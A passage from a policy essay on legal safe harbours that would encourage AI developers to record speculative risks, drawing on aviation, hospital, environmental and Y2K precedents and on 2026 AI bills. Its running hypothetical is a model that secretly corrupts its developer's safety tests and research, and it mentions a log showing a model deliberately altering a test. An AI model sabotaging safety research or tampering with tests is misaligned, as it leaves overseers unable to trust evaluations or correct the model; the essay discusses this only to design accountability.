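The *Premera* ruling supports this division. The judge refused to protect the audits but said privilege would cover a draft sent to a lawyer for legal advice. The ruling would also protect a document the lawyer wrote from the audits to prepare for litigation. A company could exploit the rule on drafts by calling an entry a draft for years, so engineers should put the entry in the working record first and ask for legal advice afterwards.

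Lawyers could still suggest corrections, but the engineer who owns the entry would decide whether to make them, and the company would keep every version. This would also protect the company, since the surviving versions helped Meta in the federal case.

Under the split, a plaintiff could still obtain the working record, so most of the litigation penalty for the company would remain. But engineers would have no reason to write legal conclusions such as "this is negligent", which can hurt a company even when they are wrong. If counsel advised against rerunning the experiments, the advice would stay confidential, but the entry would have to record that nobody had rerun them and who had made that decision.

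## Do safe harbours get more risks written down?

A safe harbour works like a bargain: somebody reports a problem, and in return the government gives up a penalty or stops courts from using the report in certain ways. Attorney–client privilege, by contrast, keeps an analysis within a small group that lawyers control. The United States has offered safe harbours to pilots, hospitals, polluters and companies preparing their computers for the year 2000. They have often produced more reports, but there is much less evidence that they made anyone safer.

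### Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report such near misses, but it could suspend their licences, so many pilots didn't trust it. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

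NASA removes names from a report before adding it to a public database. The FAA's *AC 00-46F* (2021) says the agency will not use a report, or information derived from it, in enforcement. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, the reporter may still escape a fine or suspension. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, an FAA page for drone operators, says this applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the reporter had no other violation in the previous five years, and the report was filed within 10 days. The protections do not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA forwards reports of them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

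These terms suit a person who has made a mistake and wants to keep a licence. They offer little to a company with a speculative risk, because the company has usually broken no rule and so faces no penalty that an agency could waive. The company mainly fears lawsuits, and the FAA's promise does not bind private plaintiffs.

ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so its safe harbour does get people to report. Nobody knows how many accidents it has prevented, because it covered the whole country from the start, which left no comparison group, and flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, such as better aircraft and collision warnings.

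Airlines have their own version, the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which employees report violations to their employer and the FAA. A committee decides whether to accept each report and can recommend corrective action, according to *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), by the DOT Office of Inspector General. The office, which audits the Transportation Department, looked into the programme after an FAA inspector complained that a fatal accident, the death of a mechanic in El Paso, had been accepted into it. AIN's *DOT IG* (2009) quotes the auditors' finding of "inconsistent use and potential abuse" and their advice to emphasise that the programme is not an amnesty. But AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* notes that American and Delta had earlier withdrawn over concerns that pilots were being punished despite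 reporting voluntarily. A safe harbour can evidently fail because it excuses too much or because people who report can't rely on its protection.

The FAA also promises not to punish air traffic controllers for mistakes they report. Claims Journal's *Federal Air Safety Program Falling Short* (2012) describes an audit which found that the agency was collecting data through this programme but not using it effectively to improve safety. According to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA was still trying to count controllers' errors accurately and identify trends.

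Error counts are hard to interpret because a good reporting scheme makes a system look more dangerous. Recorded errors by air traffic controllers rose by about half between 2009 and 2010, and the FAA credited better reporting. But errors also rose at the centres that handle high-altitude traffic, where software had been detecting them automatically for years. Controllers' willingness to report should have made little difference there, so part of the increase was probably real. If an AI developer's register filled with speculative risks, the developer would also struggle to tell better reporting from greater danger, and would have no automatic count to check against.

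### Hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is closer to what an AI developer would want, because it protects written analysis from plaintiffs. Congress passed it after a 1999 Institute of Medicine report estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals.

A hospital that wants the protection prepares its analysis for a "patient safety organisation", an outside body on a federal list, which compares reports from many hospitals and gives advice. The act doesn't require the hospital to fix anything. Plaintiffs can't obtain the analysis in discovery or use it in court, and regulators generally can't demand it either. The protection covers near misses and unsafe conditions even if nobody was hurt, but not the patient's medical record or other documents that exist separately from the analysis. In a criminal case, a judge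 can examine the material privately and release it if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

The protection also excludes records that a hospital must keep for some other reason. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not withhold incident reports that state law required, even though it had also placed them in its protected system. An AI version of the act could have the same problem, since California, New York and Illinois already require developers to submit summaries of certain risk assessments.

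In a 2019 survey by the federal health department's inspector general, 59% of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent future harm. The 80% figure reflects the hospitals' own opinion, and nobody compared their injury rates with those of hospitals that hadn't joined.

An earlier study by the same office shows why legal protection may not be enough. Reviewers searched Medicare patients' records from October 2008, when the act was barely in operation, for harm that the hospitals' reporting systems should have caught. The systems had captured only about 14% of it. Staff had not considered most of the missed events reportable, so better protection from lawsuits would not have led them to report those events. Staff at an AI company may be even less likely to recognise a speculative risk as reportable, because it has not yet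 injured anyone.

### Companies that report their own pollution

Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that find and disclose their own violations. Under the current policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60 days can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine. If the company meets the other conditions but found the violation by chance, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. The EPA can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the law. It offers no reduction for repeat violations or for those that cause serious harm.

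About half the states went further and gave companies immunity from some penalties or a privilege that kept audit reports out of court, or both. The EPA opposed the privilege because it could hide evidence of wrongdoing.

The evidence is better for environmental violations than for aviation or medicine, because companies could choose whether to disclose and states chose different laws. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that plants were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed. In 2011 they reported that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. This is the best evidence from any of these schemes that more reporting can accompany more safety, although managers who volunteer a violation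 may have been planning to improve anyway.

Other results are less encouraging. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor, such as missing paperwork. A 1998 survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that the state laws led companies to carry out more audits.

The pattern suggests that lower penalties work best when a company also expects an inspection. An inspector is unlikely to find a speculative AI risk before the company does, so a voluntary scheme might collect many entries about late paperwork but few about models that undermine safety research.

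### The year 2000 disclosure act

The closest precedent for a safe harbour covering speculative risks is the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which Congress passed in October 1998. Many older computers stored years as two digits, so nobody could be sure how they would behave when 99 became 00. Companies needed to know whether their suppliers' systems would work, but suppliers feared that an honest answer would be used against them in court.

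The act protected companies in two ways. A plaintiff suing over an inaccurate statement about a company's readiness generally had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the company had known it was false, had meant to mislead or had been reckless. And if the company labelled a document a "year 2000 readiness disclosure", a plaintiff generally could not use the document against the company to prove that its contents were true. A supplier could therefore write "our billing software may fail on January 1" without giving its customers proof that the software was defective, though they could still prove the defect with other evidence.

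The protection did not apply to government enforcement, and a judge could lift it for bad faith or fraud. It also covered only disclosures that a company issued or published, because Congress wanted companies to warn one another. An engineer's note in an internal register was not protected.

Nobody can say how much the act achieved, because it applied nationwide and left no comparison group. In February 1999 a Senate committee still found disclosure poor and cited fear of lawsuits as a common reason. Congress passed a second law that July to limit the lawsuits themselves. Few serious failures occurred on January 1, 2000, so courts had little occasion to test either law.

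The year 2000 problem was also much easier to write about than sabotage by a model. Engineers understood the mechanism, could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward, and knew the deadline. The invented register entry about a model that undermines its developer's safety research has no such date, so a safe harbour for it would need to set one.

### What the AI laws and bills protect

Several American legislatures have considered safe harbours for AI developers. None of the following measures would stop a plaintiff from using an internal risk entry in an ordinary negligence case.

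| Law or bill | Status | What the company gets | What it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas H.B. 149 | In force since January 2026 | No state penalty for certain violations it finds itself | Find them through testing, outside feedback, state guidelines or a qualifying internal review |
| Federal RISE Act | In committee as of June 2026 | Immunity for some errors when professionals use its model | Publish and update documents about the model |
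| Illinois SB 3444 | In committee as of March 2026 | Immunity for critical harms | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report |
| California SB 813, early version | Replaced before passage | Immunity for harms from certified models | Have a private body certify the model |
| California SB 813, final version | Signed September 2026 | An audit counts as relevant evidence | Nothing, since audits are optional |
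| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill text dated July 2026 | Limited access to its confidential reports | Send quarterly risk summaries and undergo audits |

Texas has the best-known protection. Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a company cannot be held liable for a violation that it discovers through its own testing, even if it follows no risk framework. If it discovers the violation through an internal review, it is protected only if it has substantially complied with a recognised standard, such as the generative AI profile from NIST, the federal standards institute. CLS Blue Sky Blog ties the defence to NIST's risk framework, but that condition applies only to internal reviews.

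The defence applies to lawsuits by the state under this act, where the penalty for a violation that can't be cured is at most $200,000. Most of the act's bans on private companies cover only intentional conduct, such as designing a system to encourage violence. A developer whose model secretly corrupted its safety tests would probably not have violated the act, so it wouldn't need the defence. The act doesn't address whether plaintiffs in other cases can use the company's records. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can also demand an account of a system's known limitations, which might lead the attorney general to the entry.

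Taken literally, the Texas defence doesn't require a company to fix the violation it discovered. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them, and a court might decide that the legislature also expected companies to fix violations they discover themselves. But a safe harbour for risk records should state the duty to fix violations explicitly.

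### Immunity and the internal record

Senator Cynthia Lummis's *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give developers immunity when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses their model to serve a client and the model makes an error. The developer would have to tell professionals about the model's known failure modes, and publish both a description of the model, including its limitations, and the main instructions that shape its behaviour. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee.

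The bill would not cover the invented entry, because no professional is serving a client when a developer's model writes research code. Where the bill does apply, a developer has 30 days to update its documents after it "discovers a new and material failure mode". If it misses the deadline and the omission causes harm, it loses immunity for that harm. The rule encourages prompt disclosure once a company knows of a problem, but it also gives the company a reason to keep calling the problem unconfirmed.

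Illinois considered a broader immunity. Under SB 3444, a developer that published its safety documents would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements. OpenAI backed the bill, while Anthropic supported a rival one. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The state later enacted SB 315, which preserves existing rights to sue.

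Both immunity bills could make an internal risk entry more dangerous to the company. Neither protects a reckless developer, so a plaintiff would have to prove recklessness, whereas without the immunity carelessness might be enough. A dated entry showing that the company knew of a danger and did not address it would be ideal evidence of recklessness. A developer could therefore publish a polished safety protocol to qualify for immunity and discourage its engineers from writing anything that might make it lose that immunity.

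An early version of California's SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits over models that a private organisation had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops that immunity and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. A careful company can thus show a jury its audit, but the plaintiff can argue that the audit missed the danger. The final text passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 67–6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. The Office of Senator McNerney calls the framework voluntary.

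Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, comes closest to the invented entry. It would require large developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, every three months by default. Only officials who need the information could see the summaries. The bill would not stop a plaintiff from requesting the company's own copy.

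It does reward one group, outside verifiers, for writing risks down. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers, and the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. A verifier with a vague worry about sabotage would therefore have a good reason to record it, even if the developer did not want it recorded.

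Kierans and colleagues suggest another incentive, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident. They think a similar cap could encourage AI developers to accept certified documentation requirements. In the earlier invented cost model, suppose a company that spends the $2 million to record and reduce the risk never owes more than $500 million in total, instead of $1 billion plus punitive damages. Its expected cost falls from $10 million to $6.5 million, so it would write the entry. But if the accident happened, victims would lose half their compensation unless the government or a shared industry fund made up the difference.

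### Protecting outside researchers

Another AI proposal uses "safe harbour" for a different problem. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should promise not to sue independent researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. Some researchers had already lost their accounts without warning. Others shared findings only with close contacts, or chose less sensitive problems to study.

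This would protect outsiders from the company, whereas a safe harbour for risk records would protect the company from the consequences of what it writes down. The proposal also covers only released models, so outsiders could not use it to check whether an internal model had corrupted the company's safety research. But if outsiders found such a problem in a released model, the company would no longer gain much by leaving it out of its own records.

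Trout and colleagues propose something more like ASRS, a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents at NIST, with compulsory disclosure for severe incidents. Anonymity would be harder to maintain than in aviation. By their count, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a reader could often guess who had written a report. A description of an unusual training method might be enough to identify the developer. Because the database would collect incidents, it would still leave out dangers that haven't caused one.

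### A rule for the invented entry

A safe harbour for speculative risks could combine parts of these schemes. The version below is an illustration, and its deadlines are only examples.

| Question | Rule for the invented entry |
|---|---|
| Who receives it? | Within 30 days, the company sends a copy to a technical agency that cannot fine it |
| What use is barred? | Plaintiffs can read the entry in discovery but can't show it to a jury, and regulators can't base a fine on it |
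| What does the company give up? | It can't argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable |
| What must it do next? | An outside reviewer approves the planned experiments, and the company finishes them within 90 days or obtains an extension |
| When does protection end? | When the company conceals something, misses the deadline, or finds evidence that the risk has become concrete |

The technical agency has the same role as NASA. It can compare entries from different developers and warn one developer about a risk another has recorded, as United's managers could have warned TWA. Safety regulators could also read the entry and use it to prevent harm, for example by inspecting the company's test software.

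The protection covers only the entry, so a plaintiff can still use the underlying facts, including the code, the test results and the engineers' testimony, as with hospital records. The bar on showing the entry to a jury resembles Viscusi's proposal for car makers, but it doesn't depend on a calculation, so an entry that lists the likelihood as "not estimable" can qualify. The bar also applies in lawsuits over unrelated accidents, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files.

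The EPA's policy requires companies to correct a problem within 60 days. This company doesn't know whether there is a problem, so it can be required to finish the experiments instead. The reviewer should approve the experiments first, so that the company can't choose the ones least likely to find anything.

Deciding when a risk has become concrete is the hardest part. Suppose the company reruns 40 experiments with independently written code, and each has a 5% chance of giving a different result by chance. Two mismatches would be unremarkable, but six or more would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time. The company and the reviewer could agree before the experiments begin that six or more mismatches will count as concrete evidence. A log showing that the model deliberately altered a test would be enough by itself.

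When a company loses protection matters as much as what triggers the loss. If a worrying result removed protection for everything the company had already written, the company would have a reason not to run the experiments. Its earlier entries should therefore stay protected, while anything it writes or decides after the result should be open to ordinary use in court. A company that conceals information or misses deadlines should lose protection for the original entry too.

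The earlier cost model shows how the rule would affect the company's finances. The assumptions are the same: there is a 50% chance that the jury sees the entry, and a jury that learns the company ignored a warning adds $1 billion in damages.

| What the company does (invented figures) | Expected cost, $ million |
|---|---|
| Records nothing | 10 |
| Records the risk, runs the experiments and keeps protection | 11 |
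| Records the risk, does nothing and loses protection | 15 |

Like the conditional shield discussed earlier, the rule makes running the experiments cheaper than ignoring the entry, but recording nothing is still cheapest by $1 million. The gap could be larger in practice, because a company that recorded nothing might persuade the court that the harm was unforeseeable. If that argument had a 10% chance of defeating the whole claim, recording nothing would cost only $9 million.

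The rule would therefore need to be paired with a duty to record speculative risks. With a $2 million gap, enforcing that duty wouldn't need to be especially harsh. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. If leaving out the entry counted as a violation and lasted 90 days, the maximum fine would be $90 million. At that level, the company would lose money on average by leaving the entry out if the chance of detection was above about 2.2%.

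### A company that logs everything and fixes nothing

Under the rule, a company could not protect itself from lawsuits just by sending the agency a long list of speculative risks. Each entry would come with approved work and a deadline. If a company listed 200 risks and did none of the work, it would lose protection for all 200 and would have given future plaintiffs a detailed account of what it had neglected.

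It could try to avoid this by proposing easy tasks, such as "monitor developments in the field", which the reviewer would have to spend time rejecting. At two days an entry, 200 entries would take one reviewer 400 working days, or nearly two years. Without enough reviewers, the agency would have a large collection of warnings it couldn't use, as the FAA did with its controllers' reports. One solution is to protect an entry only provisionally until a reviewer accepts it, and to start with the most severe risks.

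The rule would still allow a more diligent company to complete every experiment, find nothing conclusive and carry on as before. A safe harbour for records can lead a company to investigate, but a different kind of law would have to set how much uncertainty is acceptable before the company trains or releases a more powerful model.

The government could test whether the rule improves safety by first applying it only to risks from internal use, leaving risks from released models under the existing law. If entries about internal use then became more numerous and more specific while entries about released models didn't, the protection would probably be the cause. Researchers should also count finished experiments and the faults they uncovered, because a company could record more risks without making its systems any safer.

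### An injured person who needs proof

Suppose the danger in the entry turns out to be real. Corrupted safety tests lead the company to release a dangerous system, and a person the system injures sues for negligence.

The victim would be better off than under the hospital law, which would hide the whole analysis. Lawyers could read the entry, question its owner and use it to find the relevant code and test results. The company couldn't dispute that the harm was foreseeable, so the victim wouldn't need the entry to prove it. The victim could still recover full compensation, and punitive damages if other evidence supported them.

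The victim could no longer show jurors the company's own words, a loss that could matter most in proving that the company took too little care. If an engineer had written that the planned tests would miss faults in one part of the software, the victim's lawyers could read the comment but would need an expert witness to make the same point in court. Experts are expensive, and jurors may trust them less than an employee who described the problem before anyone was hurt.

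A judge could reduce this disadvantage by letting the jury see a passage if the victim has no other reasonable way to prove the same fact. The exception would need to be narrow, because if judges granted it routinely, lawyers would tell engineers to assume that a jury will read every entry, and the engineers would be as cautious as they were without the safe harbour.
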